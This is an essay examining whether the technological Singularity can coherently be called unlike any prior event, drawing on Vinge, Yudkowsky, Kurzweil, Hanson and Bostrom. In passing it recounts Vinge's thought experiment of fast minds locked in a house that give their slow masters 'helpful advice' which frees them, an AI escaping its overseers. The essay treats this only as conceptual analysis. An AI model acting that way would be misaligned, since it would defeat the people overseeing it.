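# Is it coherent to call the technological Singularity an event unlike anything else?

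## What is meant by an event unlike anything else

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transformation of the world that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Many who write about it expect superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some go further and describe the Singularity as an event to which nothing in earlier experience or reasoning applies. Critics reply that no event could fit this description. The dispute is about what the words can mean, so a person can take a side without having a view on whether or when a Singularity will happen.

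### Vinge's essay and von Neumann's remark

The description comes mostly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he argued that technology would produce greater than human intelligence within thirty years. He listed four ways this might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could link themselves closely to machines, or biologists could improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, included in a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still thought those dates reasonable.

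Vinge defined the Singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that from the human point of view the change will be "a throwing away of all the previous rules". In his account, science fiction writers who tried to work out realistically what technology will do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and their most careful extrapolations ended in "the unknowable". For what happens a month or two after the event, he had "only analogies to point to", and the one he named was the rise of humankind.

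These phrases invite the charge of incoherence. A model here is any simplified picture from which people draw expectations, such as a theory of prices or a rule of thumb about how long inventions take to spread. Taken literally, "all the previous rules" would include arithmetic and the law of gravity, and nothing else in the essay suggests that Vinge meant those. He went on to make fairly definite statements about the world after the Singularity. Its minds would exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and parts of a self might be copied and merged. He thought the new era too different for the ordinary frame of good and evil, but he also thought it fitted a "larger tradition of change and cooperation" perhaps older than life. The essay therefore contains both sweeping denials and specific comparisons, and a reader has to decide which of them to take literally.

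Vinge found a forerunner in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live. Humanity seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". People often attribute the line to von Neumann, but it is his friend Ulam's summary of their conversation, written without quotation marks. The line also claims less than its reputation suggests, because human affairs as hunter-gatherers knew them did not continue after the spread of farming, and archaeologists describe life both before and after that change.

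In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*, Vinge said that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He read von Neumann as saying that progress would make the situation unknowable, whereas for him the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than human. But Ulam's sentence doesn't mention what anyone could know, so it was Vinge who introduced the idea of unknowability.

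The word has since spread to related ideas. According to a page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divides them into three schools. Ray Kurzweil's followers mean the result of steady exponential growth in information technology, and Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045. I. J. Good's followers mean an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself and so gets better at improving itself. The third school, "Event Horizon", is Vinge's, and holds that nobody can foresee what minds greater than their own will do. Academic critics tend to start from growth. For example, *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes the hypothesis to name some quantity and to claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, leading to a discontinuity in human history. A person could accept all of that and still expect to understand the outcome.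 The charge of incoherence is aimed at Vinge's idea and later ideas based on it.

### The two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x, which grows from 1 to 10 to 1,000 as x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, and is undefined at zero. A function can also have a singularity without growing to infinity. The absolute value function, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, equals zero at zero but has a singularity there because its slope jumps from −1 to 1.

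A singularity is a property of a description, here a formula, and the formula fails at a particular point. It can still work beyond that point. For example, 1/x is undefined at 0 but equals one half at 2. If history had a singularity in this sense, old models would fail at the transition, but they might or might not fail afterwards.

Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Arbitrarily close to such a point, a function of complex numbers takes values as near as one likes to any number, so its behaviour on the way to the point gives no hint of where it is heading. This would fit a claim of total unpredictability, but nothing in Ulam's sentence shows that he or von Neumann had the technical meaning in mind. On the next page, Ulam uses a different mathematical idea to describe how von Neumann forecast political events. He wrote that von Neumann's knowledge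 of history led him to "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure by which mathematicians extend a function from a region where they know it into regions where they do not. For example, the sum 1 + x + x² + x³ and so on has a finite value only when x lies between −1 and 1. Within that range it equals 1/(1 − x), a formula that also gives values for every other x except 1. With complex numbers, one can go around x = 1 and continue the function on the other side. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but the new calamity he expected soon after it did not come.

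The image from physics is the black hole, a region of space and time from which nothing can escape. Vinge used it in his earliest published piece on the subject, a January 1983 column in *Omni* that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in part. He wrote there that the coming change would be no easier to see into than "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". The physical comparison in the 1993 essay is with the shock wave that forms in a gas at the critical speed, and the essay doesn't mention black holes.

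Popular accounts of the Singularity confuse two features of a black hole, the event horizon and the singularity. The event horizon is the black hole's boundary, and no signal from inside it reaches anyone outside. General relativity, physicists' theory of gravity, still works at the horizon and describes what happens to a traveller who crosses it. The singularity lies deeper in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. The most widely accepted criterion for one is a path through spacetime that ends after a finite time for a traveller on it. Many physicists take such a result as a sign that general relativity itself is breaking down and needs a successor, while others hope for new kinds of phenomena. The physicist Stephen Hawking,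 quoted in a text from the Long Now Foundation, wrote that at the singularity the laws of science and our ability to predict the future "would break down".

A black hole's horizon and its singularity suggest different kinds of ignorance. People outside the horizon can't know what is behind it, but someone who crossed it would find out. At the singularity the theory itself fails, so a change of position wouldn't help. Neither image supports the idea that no concept at all could apply, since physicists know a good deal about black holes, including where their own theory stops working.

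In *Singularity*, a September 1998 message to an internet mailing list, Vinge (1998) agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the change as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" reminded him of past technical horizons, to which flexible human minds had adjusted, and he expected a difference more like that between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He also doubted that the person who crossed would be the same person afterward. He noted that one could call a child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that "horizon" seems the wrong word for it.

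That message was part of a wider debate. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that its editor, the economist Robin Hanson, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and that 13 did so and Vinge answered them. Vinge denied that his version implied that anything becomes "infinite", and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name. He had liked the metaphor for its idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. This is a good deal milder than the language of 1993, since needing a more complicated description does not mean that no description is possible.

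### "Incommensurable"

Writers who want to say that the world after the Singularity is beyond comparison sometimes call it "incommensurable", a word that also began in mathematics. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit, however small, goes into each of them a whole number of times. Greek mathematicians discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. Suppose they had one, and that the longest such unit fitted m times into the side and n times into the diagonal. Then m and n could not both be even, because a unit twice as long would also fit. By Pythagoras's theorem, n² = 2m², so n² is even, and therefore n is even. Writing n as 2k gives 4k² = 2m², or m² = 2k², so m is even too. This is a contradiction, so the side and the diagonal have no common unit.

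The Greeks could still compare the side and diagonal of a square, even though no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and one can calculate further decimals.

In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories. They argued that a deep change of theory alters the meanings of its terms, so that rival theories share no neutral vocabulary for stating and measuring everything each of them claims. For example, astronomers who followed Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, while Copernicus did the reverse, so a sentence about "the planets" changed meaning between the two systems. Kuhn later narrowed the claim. Applied to the Singularity, the word has a stronger sense, that two things share no measure or vocabulary in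 which they could be compared. This goes well beyond the mathematical sense, in which the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, and it is doubtful that it was ever true of Ptolemy and Copernicus.

### Three claims of different strength

"Unlike anything else" can stand for at least three claims.

The strong claim is that nothing in prior experience or reasoning applies to the Singularity or to what follows it. On this view, no concept, law or comparison that people now have will be true of anything in the world after the Singularity.

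The moderate claim is that what follows the Singularity will be harder to understand, in kind and not only in degree, than the results of any earlier advance. Someone making this claim might say that a gifted engineer could spend a lifetime on the new machines and never grasp how they work, which was not true of steam engines or computers.

The weak claim is that forecasts will fail sooner and more often after the Singularity than they do now. For example, a one-year forecast would be about as reliable as a thirty-year forecast is today.

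Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. People knew that willow bark eased pain long before anyone could explain why, so it is possible to predict something well while understanding it poorly. Meteorologists, by contrast, understand the physics of the air quite well, but their detailed forecasts still fail within a couple of weeks. If a defender shows that technology is becoming harder to forecast, that supports the weak claim, but either of the others would need further argument.

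Vinge's own statements fit all three claims. "Our old models must be discarded" reads like the strong claim, and the science-fiction writers' opaque wall is closest to the weak one. In 1998 he reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is the moderate claim, and Vinge thought it "still very credible". He also said that his intuition favoured a "strong version" of unknowability, in which humans could not understand superhuman minds even slowly and in a general way. But he had no "killer argument" for it and had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Even this version falls short of the strong claim as defined here, because people could still know, for example, that such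 minds need energy.

Vinge was even less strict in practice. In another message of that month, also titled *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) wrote that the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted", and that he liked to speculate about it after admitting that he had no business doing so. He then ranked the possible outcomes. He considered a very "hard takeoff", a transition that he elsewhere put at a few hundred hours, the most likely. Next came no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. The ranking covers how the change might arrive and includes little about the world after it. Still, he could not have made it if he believed that no present reasoning applied to the event.

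Hanson, one of the sharper critics in the exchange, wrote in *Singularity* (1998) that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the more moderate "qualitatively less understandable". The strong claim nevertheless persisted in the wider literature, and the vivid phrases of 1983 and 1993 still circulate without the later qualifications.

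### Incoherent, false, untestable, useless

Critics of the Singularity also make several different objections, and not all of them are charges of incoherence. A claim is incoherent if it fails to describe a possible state of affairs. "There is a largest whole number" is incoherent because adding 1 to any whole number gives a larger one. A claim that is merely false, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", describes a possible state of affairs that does not obtain. "Everything in the universe, rulers included, doubled in size last night" looks untestable, at least if the laws of nature adjusted to match, yet many philosophers would say that it makes sense. "The future will hold surprises" is coherent, testable and almost certainly true, but useless to anyone with a decision to make.

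The objections of 1998 show how easily these complaints are confused with one another. Once Hanson had accepted the milder wording, he turned to timing. He thought most people would grant that descendants a billion years from now might be very hard for us to imagine, but he found it radical to suggest that so great a change would take only a few years. That is a complaint that the claim is false, or that Vinge had not supported it. In his earlier commentary, which Vinge quotes, Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. That is a complaint that the idea is useless, or worse, and a coherent idea could have the same effect.

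The distinction matters because each charge needs a different kind of support. A list of failed prophecies may make a Singularity look unlikely, but it cannot show that the description is incoherent, since people can only check a prophecy if it has a meaning. A proof that nobody could test the claim today also doesn't settle whether it makes sense. To show that the claim is incoherent, a critic has to show that the meaning of its words rules out every possible case. A critic who shows this for the strong claim would still need a separate argument against the moderate one.

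The rest of the dispute depends on several questions. Could an event lie outside every concept that people have, and could anyone meaningfully say that it did? Are there thoughts that a human mind could never follow, no matter how long it studied or how patiently it was taught? If there are, how much could people still predict about the minds that think them? Which past events and predictions make a fair comparison, and would accelerating change make such comparisons invalid or only harder to draw?

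## Why proponents say the past will be no guide

Vinge and Yudkowsky between them gave four arguments that past experience will be of little help in predicting the world after a Singularity. The arguments start from different premises and support claims of different strength, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Testing ideas faster

In his NASA talk *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared how animals and humans solve problems. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. If the climate turns cold, a species grows thicker fur over many generations because the animals with thin fur leave fewer young. Humans can test ideas in their heads. Someone who wants to cross a stream on a log can picture the log breaking and look for a thicker one. Vinge thought that this ability let humans solve many problems thousands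 of times faster than natural selection does. Machines could run such tests much faster still, and he concluded that the result would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

The conclusion assumes that the pace of change depends mainly on how fast anyone can test possibilities, and that machines will test them much faster than brains do. The first assumption looks more doubtful, since a drug trial takes time however fast anyone thinks. Vinge would probably reply that an observer of the first humans could have had the same doubt. In a March 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he explained that he had palaeolithic hunters in mind, not modern people with factories. Natural selection can adapt a predator to new prey, but slowly, whereas people could learn to hunt it. He said that humans must have looked "preternaturally fast"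 to the local animals.

Vinge's second, more recent example was Slammer, a computer worm that, as he remembered the studies, reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about 20 minutes. In an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, he used both examples to argue that a hard takeoff was possible. In the interview he said it would take about a hundred hours. He admitted that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity found such speed unbelievable, but he found it frightening and not so implausible.

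If this argument works, it supports the weak claim. Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away, if they ever came, to arrive within the next century. Read as an average, that makes progress ten thousand times faster, so thirty years of progress at the old pace would take about a day. A forecaster whose methods had worked for thirty years ahead could now forecast only about a day ahead. But she might still fully understand each new machine once she had time to study it.

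Vinge saw that speed alone would not make a mind hard to understand. He called a mind like a human one that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity." He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that speed, a mind would live through about 19,000 years in one week of outside time, and Vinge expected it to burn out in a few weeks. It would still think the sort of thoughts that humans have. To show how "strong superhumanity" differs, he asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking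 about the strong kind.

### The goldfish and the flatworm

Vinge compared species to show what a difference in kind might be like. In the 2008 interview, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He put it most strongly in *Singular Visionary*, a magazine interview with Kelly (1995), where he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

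The goldfish could watch the whole interview from a bowl on the table, but however long it watched, it could not form the idea of a question, or of a recording that strangers will listen to later. If superintelligent minds were as far beyond humans as humans are beyond goldfish, people could see everything those minds did and still not understand it.

This is also why Vinge set aside historical precedents. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that the Singularity would be "qualitatively different" from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture, because the intelligence of the leading players afterwards would be beyond us. A farm labourer of 1700 would be bewildered by a cotton mill of 1850, but the people who built the mill had the same kind of brain as he did. They could have explained it to him, and his descendants did learn to run it. The same is true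 of every revolution in recorded history, so anyone who reasons from the steam engine to the Singularity is relying on a case that lacks the one feature Vinge thought decisive.

Vinge's 2007 talk shows how much weight he put on that feature. In it he supposed that no Singularity would happen, and sketched human history for tens of thousands of years ahead. He described three possible courses: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a long golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. But with a Singularity, he wrote, long-term thinking becomes impractical almost by definition. Settlements in space would probably still matter, but they would be "embedded in inconceivabilities". He hesitated to speculate even about the year 2040 if humans were no longer in charge, though he would speculate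 about the year 20,000 if they were.

Still, Vinge kept looking for precedents. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind and the beginnings of all life on Earth, and suggested that the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian Explosion might be a better match. Many new kinds of complex animal arose in that period, some 500 million years ago, over millions of years. Vinge thought the coming era could see as much variety in decades. The comparison also led him to pose a research question about whether the first new kinds of mind to arrive would block the others.

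The comparison with animals therefore supports at most the moderate claim. Critics dispute whether any mind could be as far beyond creatures with language as those creatures are beyond goldfish. Even if one could, it would follow only that human history contains no good precedent for the Singularity. The rise of humankind would still be a precedent, and anyone who argues from it is already applying past experience. The strength of Vinge's own wording also varied over the years. He wrote "completely unknowable" in 1995, the milder "qualitatively less understandable" in 1998, and only "less knowable/predictable than before" in 2005. In 2007 he returned to the comparison with flatworms.

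### Minds that can be copied and merged

Vinge's remaining argument concerns the self. Discussing immortality with Kelly, he argued that a human mind has too little depth to use a lifespan of 10,000 years and would come to resemble a tape playing in a loop. To go on living in any worthwhile sense, it would have to grow. But a mind that had grown a million times larger would resemble the original person about as much as the person resembles the fertilised egg he came from. Kelly objected that this sounded more like birth than death. Vinge compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye. It turns a bathtub quite blue, and some blue remains when the bathtub is emptied into a swimming pool, but eventually it is like a thimbleful in the Atlantic.

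Vinge expected other changes besides growth. Strongly superhuman minds could also copy parts of themselves, merge with others, and expand or shrink to suit a problem. This matters because most forecasts about human affairs count people and assume that each stays the same person. An economist who predicts wages needs to know how many workers there are, and a judge who sends someone to prison assumes that the same person will come out. Suppose that a mind makes a thousand copies of itself in the morning, and that the copies work separately all day and merge again at night. It isn't clear whether the economist should count one worker or a thousand, and her forecast depends on the choice. For a similar reason, Vinge doubted that the ordinary frame of good and evil would still fit, since it assumes isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through very limited channels such as speech. He added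 that the new era would be strange however kindly it came about.

This argument is that specific notions people use to make predictions would no longer fit. Unlike the goldfish comparison, it does not require that anyone fail to understand anything, since a reader can easily follow the story of the thousand copies. It may overstate how badly those notions would fail. Companies already split, merge and change size, and economists and lawyers manage to reason about them, although they do it partly by keeping track of the human beings inside.

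This argument doesn't support the strong claim either, and Vinge didn't claim that it did. He thought that some notions of ethics would apply in that era, and suggested that there might be rules for distinguishing oneself from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Knowledge, memory and thought, he wrote, "need never be lost". The argument does support the moderate claim for one area, social life, where the basic units of description might change.

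### Yudkowsky's argument from lost foundations

Yudkowsky contributed a comment, limited to 1,500 words, to the exchange that Hanson organised in 1998. He expanded on it in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which he described as a series of educated guesses. He thought that two barriers, which he called complexity and simplicity, kept humans from understanding the Singularity.

The complexity barrier is a version of Vinge's goldfish comparison that uses numbers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules, and its "states" are the internal conditions it can be in between steps. Yudkowsky imagined a process that no Turing machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ states could carry out. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is ten thousand times too few. A person with endless time and paper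 could still work through the process step by step, but Yudkowsky denied that this would count as understanding, since a dog might learn to push the symbols around too. He doubted that a real Singularity would involve anything so large, and gave more weight to a second version, in which a program is short but has so many interacting parts packed into it that no human could form a useful summary of it.

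The simplicity barrier is the more original idea. Yudkowsky argued that people imagine the future by taking the world they know and changing something in it. Everything they don't think to change remains as a default assumption. These assumptions come from observing what is normal, which is the result of a long chain of causes. He thought every such chain began with evolution, the physics of everyday objects, or game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose). If all three no longer applied, the assumptions that depend on them would fail too.

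He expected superintelligent minds to remove the influence of evolution, everyday physics and game theory. Evolution can sometimes beat intelligent design, but not superintelligent design, so nothing in the new world would look as though it had evolved. Everyday physics is wasteful. A basketball in flight uses septillions of particles, which could be doing quantum computation, just to trace a simple curve. Minds that wanted computing power would simulate the ball and put the rest of the matter to use. Game theory underlies the social emotions, and through them most of human society, but superintelligent minds might not compete at all. If they did, their methods would be either so simple that they needed no conscious attention or so complicated that the result did not resemble a society.

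Yudkowsky drew on his experience of programming to argue that such minds would rebuild the world rather than just modify it. Programmers have almost complete control over their code, but they revise it more often than they replace it because they lack time and patience. When they have a real insight, though, they discard large amounts of code at once, and Yudkowsky reported deleting hundreds of kilobytes after insights of his own. He inferred that the more control and intelligence a designer has, the less of the old design survives. A superintelligent designer wouldn't get bored and could make any change easily, so an old feature would survive only if the designer would have invented it anyway. Yudkowsky therefore held that anyone arguing about life after the Singularity must be able to explain the argument to an AI that starts with no assumptions.

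He also considered that humans might survive unchanged, in a protected world of their own. They would keep their foundations but live beside the Singularity rather than in it. People who accepted greater intelligence would lose the foundations gradually. Hope and fear, for example, might not survive in a mind that knew the exact probability of every outcome. He concluded that the Singularity is "beyond our comprehension", at least in its internal processes "if not necessarily the external goals".

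Yudkowsky's argument comes closer to the strong claim than any other from this period. Vinge's comparison with animals concerns what people could grasp, and his argument about the self concerns one family of concepts, whereas Yudkowsky's argument challenges nearly every expectation that people bring from ordinary life. Even so, it does not amount to a claim that nothing applies, because it depends on things that Yudkowsky thought he knew. For example, he had to assume that quantum computation would still be possible in order to say that a basketball wastes it.

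Yudkowsky's reasoning also has a gap. He wrote that everyday physics will "definitely" go because it is wasteful. But earlier in the same essay, he listed whether superintelligent minds would still care about efficiency as an open question. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides, and that the arguments changed from month to month. If that question is open, the wastefulness of everyday physics doesn't show that it will definitely go.

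In practice he reasoned freely about the aftermath. He used his three questions to work out what would happen to humanity in each case. For instance, humans would die if the new minds needed atoms and did not value humans. He also listed sixteen ways in which ordinary human life might continue alongside superintelligence, and graded them from "not plausible" to "moderate probability". One of the two he graded highest was that the new minds would find this universe inhospitable and leave. He was even inclined to bet that whatever humans could observe of the new minds' behaviour would follow a few simple rules.

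### Three schools and their conflict

Nine years later, Yudkowsky no longer presented himself as a defender of incomprehensibility. Yudkowsky (2007), a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work, described the three schools set out earlier, calling Kurzweil's "accelerating change". He named Vinge as the only advocate of the event horizon and listed himself with Good under the intelligence explosion. The 1998 essay had already described an AI that improves itself, so the change is partly one of emphasis. But the position he now claimed includes forecasts about minds greater than human. For example, he wrote that it was "one good bet" that people who had enhanced their brains with computers would use their new intelligence to design better enhancements.

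Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. For accelerating change, the core claim is that new technology speeds the development of more technology, so people who expect only as much change as they have seen in their lifetimes will underestimate it. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise predictions of when a technology will arrive. For the event horizon, the core claim is that minds smarter than human will make the future different in kind from anything that new gadgets could bring about. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because one must be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. For the intelligence explosion, the core claim is the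 self-improvement already described. The strong claim is that each improvement will on average set off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Kurzweil is the clearest case, because he treats the past as a very good guide to the Singularity, provided the right curve is fitted to it. He traces a single exponential trend in computing from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and he expects it to continue. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has said more than once that AI will match people at every task by 2029. He says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the AI they have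 created. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 percent, though some independent estimates are much lower.

Vinge used such curves as well. In 1993 he based his date for greater-than-human intelligence largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Predicting that date is consistent with the event horizon view, since human engineers do all the work up to that point. The conflict arises with forecasts of what comes after, such as Kurzweil's for 2045, which is sixteen years after the date by which he expects machines to match people at everything. On the strong event horizon view, nobody can say what designers smarter than humans would do in those sixteen years. They might keep to the curve, or they might lose interest in computing power. On the strong intelligence explosion view, the curve is wrong because progress would speed up once it ran at the speed of transistors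 instead of nerve cells, so 2045 would be far too late. Yudkowsky's own example of the conflict was a person who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099.

The event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict in much the same way. To say that the first superhuman minds will quickly improve themselves until they reach physical limits is to predict what they will do, which nobody could do if their actions were absolutely unpredictable. A person who finds the intelligence explosion convincing therefore has a reason to reject the strong event horizon claim, but not the core claim, which is close to the moderate claim. Absolute unpredictability is the weak claim taken to its limit, and not quite the strong claim, because people might fail to foresee an event and still have the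 concepts to describe it afterwards.

### Vinge's view in 2008

Asked about the event horizon in the 2008 interview, Vinge told Orban that he probably supported the idea more strongly than most people. But if the transition took years, he said, people would probably use the new technology to raise their own intelligence as they went along, and his claims about unintelligibility could be right and still be "a moot point". Vinge recalled a 1982 conversation with the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity". Moravec thought the change would look smooth to anyone who took part in it. Vinge remembered him saying, "I intend to ride that curve," and adding that it would be quite clear to him what was going on.

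On this view, what comes after the Singularity is incomprehensible to a person who stays as people are now. This is compatible with the moderate claim, which is naturally read as being about such people. The strong claim is harder to defend, because a person who became more intelligent by stages would use her experience at each stage to make sense of the next. Vinge did not regard this route as safe. In 2010 he called humans "naturally bloody-minded" and worried about what would happen if their intelligence increased greatly and abruptly. But he told Orban that what humanity did during a slow transition would clearly affect the outcome, and he hoped that the effect would be beneficial.

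## Why critics call the claim incoherent

Most of the critics' objections form a dilemma. If a defender makes the strong claim that nothing in prior experience or reasoning applies to the Singularity, she undermines it, because she needs prior experience and reasoning to say what she is talking about. If she means only that people will fail to foresee what happens, that is probably true, but it was also true in 1500 and in 1900, so it gives no reason to consider the Singularity unlike all other events.

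The critics seldom argued both halves together. In the 1998 exchange, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg mainly attacked the idea of the unknowable. Later writers, including Timothy Lee, Nick Szabo and Tim Tyler, mainly complained that the future has always been hard to predict. Lee and Szabo both called the idea "incoherent", but most of their arguments for this would show only that it is trivial.

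### The strong reading

To talk about the Singularity, a speaker has to say which event she means. Vinge's readers know it as a fast technological change that will begin with minds more intelligent than human ones. These are all familiar concepts. In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that comparison makes sense only if the concept of speed applies to the Singularity too. If no present concept is true of the Singularity, then it isn't fast, or technological, or even an event, and the speaker has withdrawn the description that told her listeners what she meant.

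A defender can answer that she used those words only to indicate what she was talking about. Just as people can talk about whatever is inside a sealed parcel without knowing what it is, she can talk about whatever follows the first superhuman mind and add that no other description applies to it. This position is coherent, but it is weaker than the strong claim, and it is hard to keep the list of exceptions short. Whatever is in the parcel must also fit inside it and weigh no more than the whole. Likewise, whatever follows the first superhuman mind comes later than human beings and has causes that include things human beings did.

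Defenders of the claim have made exceptions to it, though not always the same ones. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the event "the Spike", suggested in 1998 that perhaps no lessons of history would apply to life after it except game theory and the laws of physics. That same year, Yudkowsky listed game theory among the foundations that might fail. They could sensibly argue about whether game theory would still hold only if some present reasoning applies to the world after the Singularity.

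The strong claim also undermines any argument for it. Any such argument relies on present reasoning about the Singularity, for example that greater minds will act in ways people cannot follow, so people's expectations will fail. If the claim is true, no such reasoning applies, including this argument. The claim could still be true, since there could be a world about which people reason badly whatever they do, but nobody could have a good reason to believe it. In his commentary, Hanson used a similar point against Vinge, noting that Vinge had arrived at his strange future minds by applying current ideas about minds.

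Ancient sceptics, who argued that reason cannot be trusted, faced much the same objection, and a defender of the claim could borrow one of their replies. She would assume, for the sake of argument, that past experience is a good guide. Past experience includes the case of the goldfish, whose own experience does not prepare it for the people around its bowl. So if past experience is a good guide, we should conclude that it won't be a good guide to the Singularity. This form of argument is acceptable, but its conclusion can be no stronger than the goldfish case supports. A goldfish can learn when its owner brings food, and be right most mornings. The case suggests that lesser minds understand greater ones badly, but not that they get everything wrong.

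Critics also find it odd that defenders explain how the Singularity is unlike anything else by using analogies to goldfish, black holes and the rise of humankind. This isn't quite a contradiction. Defenders use the goldfish analogy to claim that superhuman minds will be to people as people are to goldfish, and something could be unlike everything else in itself but still have a familiar relation to other things. But once defenders use that relation to tell people about the Singularity, others can examine it and may draw a different lesson.

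In the messages that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged, the programmer Hal Finney tried to make the comparison with insects precise. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans shows little. He looked instead for something that insects can do. An insect behaves as if it had a model of the world. A butterfly, for example, finds flowers and avoids large animals. Such models often still work when the large animal is a person. The butterfly flees the collector, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived very well off human beings. Finney concluded that people might predict a few simple things about posthuman minds while missing nearly everything that mattered to those minds.

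One objection from that summer was that the proponents contradicted themselves. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, passed on a complaint by Damien Sullivan, another contributor, about their use of the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could carry out by following fixed rules. People rely on it when they argue that a computer could match a brain, and Sullivan thought it "a bit incoherent" to then expect the computer to do something that no Turing machine can. A mind that fitted both descriptions would be impossible, but Vinge did not need one. He replied to Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. A mind could be far too large and fast for anyone to follow and still calculate nothing beyond the reach of a Turing machine.

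Bostrom found three separate claims in Vinge's writing: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came after. If the first two came true but people could predict a good deal about the result, we could say either that there had been no Singularity or that Vinge had described it wrongly. Bostrom considered this choice purely verbal, though useful to settle. It determines how much damage a contradiction would do. If total unpredictability is part of the definition and turns out to be contradictory, then "the Singularity", like "the largest whole number", describes nothing possible. If it is only a prediction about an event defined in other ways, the prediction fails but the event remains possible. Proponents were divided. Vinge put the arrival of superhuman intelligence first and treated the rest as its consequences. Yudkowsky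 (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, listed unknowability as a feature of his own concept, alongside greater intelligence and changes in the basic rules.

### Objections from bad consequences

Bostrom's main objection was practical. He noted that unpredictability in Vinge's sense is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot find out what the world will be like after the Singularity, not just that they don't know yet. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not anticipate how their present actions would affect the world after it.

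In standard decision theory, the expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an official must choose between a careful design for the first superhuman machine and a hasty one. A good outcome is worth 100, a bad outcome is worth 0, and the careful design costs 10 more on the same scale. If she has no idea how the design affects the outcome, she has to give both the same chance of success, say 50 percent. Each is then worth 50 before costs, and the extra cost brings the careful design down to 40. It would be worth 10 less than the hasty design at any shared probability. But if she has grounds for putting the careful design's chance above 60 percent while the hasty one stays at 50, the careful design has the higher expected value.

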